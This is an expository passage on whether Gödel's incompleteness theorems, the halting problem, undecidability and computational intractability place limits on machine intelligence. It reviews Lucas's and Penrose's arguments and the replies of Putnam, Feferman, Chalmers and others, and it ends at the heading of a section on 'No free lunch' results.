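The work went well for most of a decade. In 1925 John von Neumann proved the consistency of a system of arithmetic that lacked the axiom of induction, which mathematicians use to prove that something holds for every whole number. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that a set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition, but without multiplication, was consistent and complete. He also gave a procedure for deciding whether any statement in its language is true, including "every number is either the sum of two equal numbers or one more than such a sum".

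In the same year Kurt Gödel, a young logician in Vienna, proved that the standard rules of logical deduction can derive everything that follows from a given set of axioms. This is now called the completeness theorem. Despite the theorem's name, a set of axioms can still be incomplete in Hilbert's sense. If you leave out Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, for instance, the remaining axioms of geometry neither prove nor disprove it. Mathematicians still had to find axioms that were complete in this sense.

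In 1928 Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna that his colleagues had established the consistency of number theory. He said that only one elementary theorem remained to be proved to do the same for analysis, the branch of mathematics that includes calculus.

Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930 and published it the following year. The philosopher Richard Zach (2006) writes that Gödel found the theorem while working towards one of the goals of Hilbert's programme, a proof that analysis was consistent.

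Hilbert had two reasons to be less confident. One of the consistency proofs he reported as progress in 1928 was flawed, as von Neumann later showed with a counterexample. The obstacle also lay in the goal itself, so success with weaker systems did not reveal it.

### What Gödel proved

In its modern form, the first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system that is consistent, contains a certain amount of the arithmetic of addition and multiplication, and has a mechanical procedure that can list all its theorems. Every such system is incomplete, meaning that its language contains at least one statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel's 1931 proof assumed something slightly stronger than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.

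All three conditions are necessary. An inconsistent system is complete but useless, because under the usual rules of logic a contradiction lets you prove anything. You could get a complete system by taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, but then no procedure could list the axioms. Presburger's system, which leaves out multiplication, is complete.

Gödel's main idea was to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave every formula and every proof in a system F its own code number, so anyone can check whether one row of symbols proves another by calculating with their two numbers. He then used this code to construct a statement G that appears to be about whole numbers but, once decoded, means that G has no proof in F.

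Suppose someone found a proof of G in F. F contains enough arithmetic to check the proof, so one could also derive in F that G has a proof. But this is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, nobody can prove G in it. G means exactly this, so G is true. To show that F doesn't disprove G either, Gödel needed his stronger assumption.

Adding G to the axioms doesn't remove the limit. G then has a one-line proof, but the new system also meets the three conditions, so it has an unprovable statement of its own. Adding that statement produces a third system with the same problem. The theorem therefore covers every system that meets the conditions, including those with axioms no one has thought of yet.

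Von Neumann was in the audience in Königsberg. He soon found a further consequence, now called the second incompleteness theorem, and wrote to Gödel, who had already discovered it. If such a system is consistent, no one can prove its consistency within it. Mathematicians believed they could carry out all the finitary methods in use inside *Principia Mathematica*, the system of Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. If so, those methods could not even prove *Principia* consistent, and Hilbert's programme could not succeed as he had conceived it.

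Much survived the two theorems. Presburger's arithmetic is still complete, and Alfred Tarski later found complete axioms for Euclid's geometry, with a procedure that decides every statement in them. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of the standard axioms for arithmetic, using a principle that goes beyond those axioms. G is provable in the next system, so Gödel did not find a truth that no system can prove. Zach (2005), in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, credits the programme with many partial successes and important advances in logic. Mathematicians in other fields went on proving theorems much as before. Some, most famously J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, later argued that Gödel's theorem limits machines but not people.

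### Barriers that aeroplanes flew through

Experts have also announced limits that turned out not to exist. In the early 1900s the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces would produce a practical machine for flying people long distances. One of his arguments was that doubling a flying machine's dimensions multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, which puts large machines at a disadvantage. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and aeroplanes soon carried passengers.

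Newcomb's geometry was correct, but a wing's lift also grows with the square of its speed. A machine twice the size that flies 41% faster gets eight times the lift, which is just enough to carry its weight. To fly faster, it needs a more powerful engine for its weight, and engineers soon built many of those. Newcomb had identified a real difficulty for designers, but he treated the engines and materials of his day as if they were fixed.

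The "sound barrier" seemed to have better support from theory. As aeroplanes of the 1930s and 1940s approached the speed of sound, drag rose steeply and pilots could lose control. Aerodynamicists also had a formula in which the pressures on a wing grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/a²), where v is the aeroplane's speed and a is the speed of sound. This factor has the same form as Einstein's γ, and it too goes to infinity as v approaches the limiting speed. But the formula is an approximation that holds only when the wing disturbs the air slightly. It fails near the speed of sound, so the infinity came from the approximation. Rifle bullets had travelled faster than sound for decades, so it was already clear that no law of nature forbade it. Aeroplanes with thinner wings and stronger engines first flew faster than sound in 1947.

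Clauser (1967), in *Conservatives*, thought mistakes of this sort were typical. He wrote that comparing old forecasts about aircraft, engines and radar with later progress always showed that the engineers and scientists had been too cautious. Their problems looked so formidable that they imagined "a natural barrier ahead", where progress would flatten out. Clauser's observation is a useful warning but a poor rule for prediction, because the top speed of vehicles had already begun to flatten out by the time he published it, as Platt had said two years earlier.

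### How to recognise a real limit

The speed of light and Gödel's theorem have three marks that the supposed barriers to flight lacked.

First, each limit concerns an exactly stated quantity or task, whereas "a practical flying machine" was a vague goal. Relativity limits the speed of any body that has mass, and anyone can check a speed with a clock and a measured distance. Gödel's theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove, and both "statement" and "prove" are strictly defined. Hilbert and his colleagues supplied much of that precision. If they had only hoped to make mathematics "secure", without saying what this meant, nobody could have proved that they would fail.

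The second mark is a derivation from premises we have good reason to accept. Gödel's premises were mathematical, and the speed limit follows from a physical theory that has passed many tests. Newcomb also reasoned from true premises, but his conclusion depended on a guess about engines as well. The formula behind the sound barrier used an approximation that fails near the speed of sound.

Finally, a fundamental limit holds for every method, as the speed of light does for every vehicle. Stine correctly noticed that the speeds of horses, trains and aeroplanes each levelled off and that a new invention got past the limit every time, but he was wrong to infer that a new invention always would. A long record of getting past the limits of particular vehicles is no evidence that anyone can get past a limit that applies to all of them.

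### A limit matters only if it lies short of the goal

A limit can have all three marks and still not prevent people from doing what they want. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so relativity doesn't stop a traveller from getting there in three days. It does rule out visiting the nearest star beyond the Sun and returning within eight years by the calendar on Earth, because that star is more than four light years away. Gödel's theorem likewise ruled out exactly what Hilbert wanted, a complete and provably consistent system for all of mathematics, but it doesn't prevent mathematicians from proving new theorems about prime numbers.

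These histories give little support to the idea that long progress usually ends at a proven limit. Hilbert's programme did end that way, after about ten years. Vehicles stopped getting faster for practical reasons, the energies of accelerators kept rising even though the particles could hardly go faster, and aeroplanes passed both of their supposed barriers. A few chosen examples can't settle how often progress meets a fundamental limit, but they help show what a critic of thinking machines would have to produce. Gödel's theorem already has all three marks, and it applies to every computer program that derives theorems from a consistent set of axioms with enough arithmetic. The open question is whether it prevents these programs from doing anything that human mathematicians can do.

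## Does Gödel's theorem set minds above machines?

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known argument that Gödel's theorem sets minds above machines. He claimed that for any machine that reasons consistently about numbers, there is a truth of arithmetic that the machine cannot produce but a person can see. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of this argument in 1989 and a more elaborate one in 1994, and concluded that the brain must depend on physics that no computer can simulate. Most logicians who have examined the argument reject it, including some who doubt on other grounds that the mind is a computer. Much of the dispute is about what a person must know to see that a Gödel sentence is true, so it helps to build one.

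### How to build a Gödel sentence

Gödel's method starts with a formal system F that contains the usual axioms of arithmetic, and constructs a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly when G has no proof in F. The language of arithmetic has no phrase like "this sentence", so G has to refer to itself indirectly. A slightly simplified version of the method takes five steps.

1. Give every symbol a two-digit code. Suppose 0 is 11, = is 12 and x is 13. The formula x = 0 then has the number 131211. A proof is a row of formulas, so it has a number too, though a very long one.
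2. Turn proof-checking into calculation. Whether y is the number of a proof in F of formula number x depends only on the digits of x and y. Gödel showed how to express this relation using addition, multiplication and logic.
3. Define what it is to fill a formula with its own number: put the formula's number in place of x. Filling x = 0 in this way gives 131211 = 0, which is false. This is also a mechanical operation on numbers.
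4. Write a formula U that contains x and means "No number is the number of a proof in F of the formula you get by filling formula number x with its own number". U has a number too. Call it u.
5. Fill U with its own number. The result is G, which means "No number is the number of a proof in F of the formula you get by filling formula number u with its own number".

But U is formula number u, and substituting u into U gives G. So G means that G has no proof in F.

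As explained in the account of Hilbert's programme, a proof of G in F would yield a proof of its negation in F. So if F is consistent, G has no proof in F, and G is true.

The word "if" in that last sentence matters, as the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, a review of Penrose's 1994 book. Let Con(F) be the sentence "No number is the number of a proof in F of 0 = 1", which expresses in arithmetic that F is consistent. Feferman points out that the ordinary axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove that G and Con(F) each follow from the other. So anyone who claims to know that G is true is in effect claiming to know that F is consistent.

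### Lucas's argument

Set out in steps, Lucas's argument is this:

1. A machine has a definite, finite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. We can write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. A machine that models the human mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence G that this machine cannot produce as true.
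4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So a person can do something that this machine cannot.
6. The same holds for any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas expected machines to outdo minds in nearly every respect, and he did not claim that people are better at mathematics. He admitted that the question on which machines fail is trivial, but a single difference is enough for his argument. He compared the dispute to a game in which the believer in machines first names a definite machine, and Lucas then finds something it cannot do. The believer may change the machine as often as he likes, but Lucas gets another turn each time.

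According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle. But Lucas allowed that a very complicated artificial system might stop being predictable from its parts and answer its own Gödel question correctly. He said its builders would then have created a mind, which would no longer count as a machine in his sense. So even if his argument is sound, it limits devices that work by definite rules but doesn't rule out every artificial thinker.

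### Why adding an axiom leaves a new gap

Adding G as an axiom lets the machine prove G, but the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own. With the extra axiom, more rows of formulas count as proofs, so step 2 describes a different relation between numbers, and the remaining steps lead to a different sentence.

Mathematicians know many natural examples of statements that a system of axioms cannot prove. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, starts with Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. If these axioms are consistent, nobody can prove their consistency from the axioms alone. Second-order arithmetic, a stronger system that also deals with sets of numbers, can prove their consistency but not its own. Third-order arithmetic can prove that second-order arithmetic is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency,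 and so on.

Lucas argued that a programmer can't get around this by giving the machine a "Goedelizing operator", which constructs the machine's own Gödel sentence, adds it as an axiom, and repeats the procedure forever. The machine then has infinitely many extra axioms, but a finite rule generates all of them, so it still corresponds to a formal system and has a Gödel sentence.

Lucas is right about that, but he also assumes that a person can always take the next step. Turing studied this question in 1939. He added consistency statements to Peano arithmetic one after another, then continued with further stages beyond the infinite list. Feferman reports that every true sentence of the same simple form as G can be proved at some stage. But no mechanical procedure covers all the stages, because specifying the later ones takes more and more ingenuity. A person who could always find the right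 continuation would surpass every machine, but nobody has shown that anyone can, and people may get stuck at some stage.

The repair can also introduce a contradiction. Penrose wrote in 1994 that adding the Gödel sentence to a consistent system leaves it consistent, but Feferman gives a counterexample. He adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. The new system is consistent, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. But adding the statement that the new system is consistent implies that Peano arithmetic, which is part of it, is consistent too, and this contradicts the false axiom. So anyone who wants to keep adding Gödel sentences needs to know more about the axioms than that they are consistent.

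### Turing on mistakes and petty triumphs

Turing had discussed this kind of argument in 1950 as the "mathematical objection", using his own 1936 theorem instead of Gödel's. Suppose we ask a machine that answers yes-or-no questions whether another machine, which we describe to it, will ever answer "Yes" to anything. If we choose the description to depend on the machine we are questioning, that machine will either answer wrongly or never answer. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his paper, Lucas (2003) says that he wrote the original in the wake of Turing's article. He chose Gödel's theorem because it gave him something more, although Turing's is easier to prove and applies directly to machines.

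Turing replied that people have asserted, but not proved, that the human intellect is free of such limits. His reply applies to step 4 of Lucas's argument. Later critics illustrated the point with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it seems to be true, and everyone else can say so. Few people would conclude that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. The parallel isn't exact, because English is much less precise than arithmetic, but it suggests that trouble with sentences about oneself may not be unique to machines.

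Turing added that when we catch a machine in a mistake of this sort, we beat only that one machine, and another may be cleverer than we are. Lucas had a good reply. Anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must think it is some particular machine, so Lucas only needs to be able to beat whichever machine his opponent names. But a machine with stronger axioms can also produce the Gödel sentence of a weaker machine, so beating a given machine doesn't show that the winner is more than a machine. To prove his point, Lucas would have to beat the machine that supposedly matches him.

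Turing also thought that people give too many wrong answers to take much pleasure in a machine's errors. This bears on step 2, because Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. Lucas answers that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. He argues that an inconsistent machine would assert any statement, whereas people withdraw a claim when they find that it leads to a contradiction.

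That is a fair description of people, but it also describes a kind of program that Lucas dismissed too quickly. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they cause trouble. Lucas thought he could apply Gödel's construction to it, since it would still follow definite rules in revising its statements. Putnam (1995) disagrees in a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose's second book on the subject. He argues that a program that imitates mathematicians would have to be able to withdraw proofs it had accepted, and that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such a program. The theorem requires a mechanical procedure that lists all of a system's theorems. We can list everything the program has asserted so far, but there may be no procedure for listing just the assertions it will never withdraw.

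### How do we know that the machine is consistent?

The philosopher and logician Hilary Putnam made the most damaging reply to step 4 in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. When a person works through Gödel's reasoning for a machine's system F, they prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove this too, because the proof needs only ordinary arithmetic. To do better than the machine, the person has to establish that F is consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so if F is as complicated as a human brain.

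For simple systems, the person seems to have an advantage. Most mathematicians are sure that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because they understand what its axioms mean and can see that they are true of the whole numbers. So they accept its Gödel sentence, which a machine limited to those axioms cannot prove. But nobody suggests that a human mind is limited to Peano arithmetic.

Lucas knew about this difficulty and gave it more space than any other. He says we have to assume our own consistency for thought to be possible at all, and that nothing prevents a person from defending this assumption with informal arguments. He concedes that these arguments fall short of proof. But the early theory of sets also seemed as natural as arithmetic until logicians found contradictions in it.

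Putnam thinks the trouble lies in the phrase "our own consistency", which can stand for two different claims. One is the ordinary statement that mathematicians' methods are consistent. The other is the enormously complicated sentence of arithmetic we would get by writing those methods out as a formal system F and constructing Con(F). Lucas has reasons to believe the ordinary statement, but his argument requires him to know the arithmetical one. He can't get from one to the other unless he also knows that F correctly describes how he thinks.

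### A machine that does not know which machine it is

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion from Lucas's reasoning, that perhaps each of us is a machine but cannot tell which one. Suppose F does capture all your mathematical reasoning. If somebody showed you a printout of F without telling you what it was, you would have no special reason to think it consistent, so you could not tell whether its Gödel sentence was true. You could therefore be a machine without contradiction.

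The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) argues in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that if our reasoning were the work of a sound formal system, meaning one that proves only truths, we could prove that the system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, but we could not prove that the system is consistent. As far as anyone knows, this is our situation.

But suppose neuroscientists scanned your brain, wrote out its program, and gave you excellent evidence that this program produces your mathematical beliefs. You might then reasonably decide that the program is consistent and accept its Gödel sentence. Chalmers points out that this would not support Lucas's argument. The evidence reached you through your senses, while Gödel's theorem concerns only what follows from F's own axioms and rules. A machine given the same evidence about itself could draw the same conclusion.

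### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion about minds from his theorem than Lucas did. Koellner sets out the reasoning with three collections of sentences. F contains every sentence that can be proved in some formal system, K contains every sentence that an ideal human mathematician could ever prove, and T contains every true sentence. We assume that the ideal mathematician proves only true sentences.

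Suppose some formal system F proves exactly the statements in K. Everything F proves is then true, so F is consistent and Con(F) is true. By Gödel's second theorem, F can't prove Con(F), so Con(F) isn't in K. Con(F) is therefore a truth of arithmetic that no human could ever prove. So either no formal system matches K, or some mathematical truths are beyond human proof.

This is Gödel's disjunction, which he called a "mathematically established fact". He stated the second possibility in terms of Diophantine problems, which concern whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. He added that both possibilities might be true. Lucas needs the first to be true. If only the second is, the mind may be a finite machine that, in Gödel's words, "is unable to completely understand its own functioning". Such a mind would mistake its failure to understand itself for a sign that its powers were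 unlimited.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical question is beyond human reason, but he did not think he had proved either claim. He hoped that a proof about minds and machines would follow once someone resolved the paradoxes about concepts that can apply to themselves, such as truth.

To test how much Gödel's disjunction can establish, Koellner grants Lucas's side an ideal mathematician who never errs and knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. The disjunction is provable in the resulting formal framework, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that nobody can prove in it that the ideal mathematician surpasses every machine. Further assumptions about human reason might make a proof possible, but they would need a defence that Gödel's theorem doesn't provide.

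### Penrose's argument from understanding

Penrose says he was close to believing that computers could think until he heard lectures on Gödel's theorem as a graduate student in Cambridge in 1952 or 1953. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he argued, much as Lucas had, that for any set of rules mathematicians trust, they can see the truth of a Gödel sentence that the rules can't prove. He said they do this by understanding what the rules mean, and concluded that such understanding can't be computation. Critics replied that Penrose, like Lucas, had assumed that mathematicians could recognise their own system as consistent.

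In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose started from a more careful claim, that mathematicians do not arrive at truths by a procedure that they could know to be sound. Putnam and Chalmers both accept something like this. But mathematicians might still use a sound procedure that nobody can know to be sound, and Penrose tried to show that this is wildly implausible. He pictured the procedure as a list of axioms and rules. If mathematicians relied on them, he thought, they would be able to see that each axiom was true and each rule valid, and therefore that the system was sound.

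Chalmers and Putnam object that a brain's program need not look like a list of axioms. Artificial neural networks, Chalmers's example, don't consist of axioms and rules of inference. Some formal system always yields the same theorems as a given program, but its "rules" may be as complicated as the program itself. Putnam imagines the program printed in a volume the size of the New York telephone directory. We could write it down, but we couldn't understand it well enough to say whether it produces only correct proofs. According to Putnam, Penrose discusses programs simple enough to understand and programs too long to write down, but overlooks the ones in between.

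Penrose (1996) asks where such a program could have come from. It would have to correctly answer questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, an ability that wouldn't have helped our remote ancestors. He thinks it more likely that natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability is not computational. Selection for general understanding is a reasonable idea, but that understanding could itself come from a program that nobody has yet described, and evolution gives no reason to think otherwise.

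### The new argument of 1994

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a different argument, which Chalmers considers much more interesting and which most of the book's reviewers missed. It avoids the question of how anyone could examine F and see that it is sound. In a simplified form, a mathematician reasons like this:

1. Suppose that F captures all the mathematical reasoning open to me.
2. My reasoning is sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound.
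3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On the same supposition, F′ is also sound, so its Gödel sentence is true.
4. I have just worked this out from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is meant to contain everything that I can work out from that supposition.
5. But by Gödel's theorem, the Gödel sentence of F′ has no proof in F′. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F may be.

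Chalmers replies that the contradiction comes from step 2, where the mathematician claims to know that his own reasoning is sound. His argument for this doesn't involve computers. Gödel's method lets us construct a sentence H that means "I do not believe H". He considers someone who can do arithmetic, knows what she believes, and is certain that she never believes a contradiction. She reasons that if she believed H, she would believe that she didn't believe it, since that is what H means, and she would also know that she did. She never believes contradictions, so she concludes that she doesn't believe H. But this conclusion is H itself, so she now believes H and has contradicted herself.

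The derivation does not assume that the thinker is a machine. An immaterial soul with the same certainty about itself would reach the same contradiction. Chalmers, who credits the central idea to Daryl McCullough, concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption. Perhaps our reasoning is sound, but we can't be certain of it in the way the new argument requires.

Penrose answered that the paradox disappears if we limit the sentences under discussion. He imagined a thinker that asserts only true sentences of the form "this computation never ends". Such a thinker can safely trust its own assertions, because H is not a sentence of that form. His example shows that some forms of self-trust are harmless, but not that the new argument works within the same limits, because the mathematician must still reason about what follows from "I am F".

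Logicians have since tried to write the argument out in full. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that the argument needs a concept of truth that applies to sentences about truth. Such concepts easily lead to paradoxes like the liar's "This sentence is false". He constructs a system that can handle them, and Gödel's disjunction is provable there too. So the new argument runs into the same paradoxes that Gödel wanted resolved before anyone claimed a proof.

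### Penrose's appeal to new physics

Penrose infers from these arguments that something in the brain does what no computer can simulate. Existing physical theories offer no obvious candidate, so he expects to find one in a still incomplete theory that will unite quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of several states at once, but a measurement finds it in only one. Penrose proposes that such combinations are unstable and collapse on their own, and that the complete theory of this process will be non-computable. He was working with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff on how this process might operate in the brain.

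Penrose's case for non-computable physics in the brain relies heavily on the arguments from Gödel, although he thinks physicists have separate reasons to revise quantum mechanics. Feferman also considers a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he says that Penrose's reasoning does nothing to strengthen that opinion. He calls the hoped-for physics of consciousness a mirage.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin also pointed out that a person produces only a finite number of words and symbols in a lifetime, so some computer program could produce exactly the same ones. In his reply, Penrose objects that a program which merely stored the answers would need an absurdly large memory, and that its author would have to understand the questions to supply correct answers. He is right that this is not a sensible way to build a mathematician. But Maudlin's point still means that we cannot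 conclude from a record of what mathematicians have proved alone that they do anything non-computable.

Even if Penrose were right, he would have found a limit on computers, not on all machines. If the brain uses a non-computable physical process, engineers might eventually build a device that uses it too.

### What AI mathematics adds

Computers have recently become very good at the kind of work Lucas and Penrose argued about. Some AI systems now write proofs in Lean, a computer language in which a program checks every step. A proof that passes almost certainly has no faulty steps, though a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. Writing such proofs is a stricter test than solving problems that ask only for final answers, because a system can reach the right answer without being able to prove it.

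Checked proofs are strong evidence about computers' practical ability, and they count against the expectation that computers would be useless at finding proofs. Some of Penrose's expectations also now look mistaken. His 1994 book includes an imaginary conversation with a robot mathematician. He wrote in 1996 that he did not believe a computer could ever talk so fluently and intelligently, but chatbots now hold conversations about Gödel's theorem.

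Lucas's argument is different, because he never denied that machines could do such things. He claimed that each machine fails at its own Gödel sentence, and a program that proves a million difficult theorems still has one if it works as a consistent formal system. The objection to Lucas is that he never showed that people can do any better with their own Gödel sentences, and machines' success on other problems doesn't affect that objection.

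The same reasoning explains why Gödel's theorem did not help predict how far AI would get in mathematics. Every theorem with a proof in Lean is a theorem of a formal system, so none of them is among the statements that system cannot prove. Feferman notes that logicians have shown how to carry out most everyday mathematics in fairly weak formal systems. A machine limited to one of these systems could in principle prove most of the theorems that mathematicians use, even if Lucas were right about the Gödel sentence it could not prove.

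## Do undecidable and intractable problems put human-level ability out of reach?

Lucas and Penrose looked for a limit on machines in a theorem about proofs, while other critics start from theorems about computation and learning. Some tasks are undecidable, meaning no single procedure gets every case right. Others are intractable, meaning a procedure exists but takes far too long on large cases. Theorems also limit what any method can learn from examples. These results would keep machines below human level only if people can do what the results rule out.

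### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that adds two numbers prints the sum and stops, while one whose only instruction is "repeat this instruction" never does. The halting problem is the task of telling, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. Turing's 1936 paper contains the main idea of the proof that no program can do this. Textbooks usually give it in a later form:

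1. Suppose somebody has written a program called Checker. You give it the text of any program and an input, and it always prints the correct answer, either "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use Checker to write another program, Contrary. When you give Contrary the text of a program, it runs Checker to find out what that program would do if its input were its own text. Contrary then does the opposite. If Checker prints "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if Checker prints "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
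3. Now give Contrary its own text. If Checker prints "stops", Contrary runs for ever. If Checker prints "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
4. Either way Checker is wrong, so there can be no such program.

This is a fundamental limit, since the proof makes no assumption about how Checker works or how fast the computer is. But it assumes that Checker must give a definite answer in every case. A program without that requirement could run the other program for an hour, then print "stops" if it has stopped, "runs for ever" if it has entered an obvious loop, and "don't know" otherwise. The proof doesn't rule out such a program, and a better version could print "don't know" less often.

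People can't answer every case of the halting problem either. For example, a short program could check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will eventually stop if Goldbach's conjecture is false and run forever if it is true, and mathematicians have been trying to settle the conjecture since 1742. Anyone who could reliably solve the halting problem could settle it from those few lines of code. To show that people escape the limit, a critic would have to show that people can eventually answer every such question, and Lucas's argument had the same gap.

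The logician H. G. Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost any question about what programs do. For example, no test can determine for every program whether it will ever print "hello". If you delete a program's printing instructions and add one at the end that prints "hello", the altered program prints "hello" exactly when the original stops, so such a test would solve the halting problem. Programmers still find plenty of bugs because they don't need a method that works on every program.

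### Testing a machine for general intelligence

Two recent preprints apply these results to AI. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities roughly as broad as a person's. Majumdar defines AGI by nine conditions, such as succeeding at most tasks, adapting quickly to a new one and using experience with other tasks to do better. A machine meets these conditions only relative to a particular mix of tasks and a fixed budget of computing, memory and time. Because meeting them depends on what the machine does, Majumdar concludes from Rice's theorem that no procedure can correctly determine from the code of every machine whether it is an AGI. An AGI therefore could not have a perfect procedure of this kind for checking itself or its successors.

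If this is right, a machine could still have every ability on the list, even though no procedure recognises all such machines. Similarly, nobody can certify a surgeon from a description of her brain, and medical schools set examinations instead. An AI that designs its own successor could likewise compare itself with the successor on a sample of tasks.

The proof also has a gap. Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run for ever, but Majumdar considers only agents that stay within a fixed budget. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, an examiner could in principle determine whether an agent qualifies by running it on all of them.

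Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a machine stop being an AGI, but the proof needs a larger change. If the definition lets an AGI fail 5% of its tasks, the proof replaces more than 5% of them with a task that the machine is known to fail. The same method would disqualify any human expert. The argument still gives a good reason to ask anyone who calls a machine general which tasks they mean. "Human-level" roughly specifies them as the tasks that people can do, though Majumdar objects that people differ too much to provide a fixed standard.

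The other preprint is about prediction. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's theorem and the halting problem with chaos, the tendency of small errors in some systems to grow exponentially. Suppose an error starts at size ε and grows by a factor of e^(λt) in time t. Leaving out a constant, it reaches the largest size you can tolerate, δ, after a time

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

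For example, suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day. If you measure today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 1.6 degrees, the forecast is useful for four days, because 0.1 doubled four times is 1.6. A thermometer ten times as accurate would add only about 3.3 days. This limit on prediction is well established, and it applies to human forecasters as much as to machines.

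Ganguly adds that a consistent reasoning program cannot calculate its own limit T for every chaotic environment. To do so, it would have to show that its error stays small from every starting point and at every moment up to T, a task Ganguly relates to the halting problem. The preprint only sketches a proof and claims no new incompleteness result. Even a complete proof would only rule out a program that can calculate its limit for every chaotic environment. A program could still estimate its limit for the weather by comparing old forecasts with what happened, as meteorologists do. Ganguly also suggests in the conclusion that the result may help to explain why long chains of reasoning "inevitably degrade", but the preprint reports no experiment and earlier describes the link to language models as illustrative.

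### Problems that take too long

A travelling salesman has to visit 20 cities and return home by the shortest route. From the first city there are 19 choices for the next, then 18, and so on. Each tour can be travelled in either direction, so the number of different tours is 19 × 18 × … × 1, divided by two, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need about two years. With 25 cities it would need about ten million years. A computer a thousand times as fast could check every tour of only 22 cities in two years.

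A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. You can arrange a pack of 52 cards in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways, yet anyone can put a shuffled pack in order within minutes, because sorting doesn't require trying them all. The travelling salesman problem also has much better methods than checking every tour, but for every known method that always finds the shortest tour, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of cities. The problem is "NP-hard", which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

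Some writers have argued that problems like this will hold AI back. Ramez Naam, for example, thinks that designing a better mind gets so much harder at each step that runaway improvement won't happen. Gwern replies to Naam and several others in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Gwern's main point is that an NP-hardness proof covers a very demanding task, finding the exact best answer in every case, including the worst.

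The worst case may be rare. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one item, moves the smaller items to one side and the larger ones to the other, and then does the same within each group. If the groups are always equal in size, sorting a million names takes roughly 20 million comparisons. If it always picks the smallest name left, it takes about 500 billion. Merge sort has a much better worst case, but as Gwern points out, quicksort is usually faster in practice. Particular cases of NP-hard problems can also be much easier than the worst case. Programs have found the exact shortest tour for one set of 85,900 cities, although no known method would do as well on every set of that size.

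An even better escape is to accept an answer that is slightly worse than the best. The following method finds a fairly short tour for cities on a flat map:

1. Keep drawing the shortest line that joins two cities not yet connected, directly or through others, until all the cities form one network. This is quick, and it gives the shortest network that connects them all.
2. The best tour must be at least as long as this network. If you remove one leg from the tour, what is left still connects all the cities.
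3. Walk all the way round the network, going along each line twice, but skip any city you have already visited by heading straight to the next new one. At the end, go home.

The shortcuts never add distance, so this tour is at most twice as long as the network, and therefore at most twice as long as the best tour. Someone can also judge a tour without knowing the best one by comparing it, as in step 2, with a length that no tour can beat. More refined methods get much closer to the best tour. Gwern reports that by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, which would add less than five kilometres to a journey of 10,000 kilometres.

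People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so the owner puts barcodes on the floor to guide it.

People don't solve the hard cases exactly either. A dispatcher planning a delivery round settles for a good route. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that P ≠ NP "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". If P ≠ NP is true, it limits all ordinary digital computers, and plausibly brains too. Naam was arguing about how fast machines might pull ahead of people, and steeply rising difficulty likewise gives no reason to think they will stop just below the human level.

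### No free lunch

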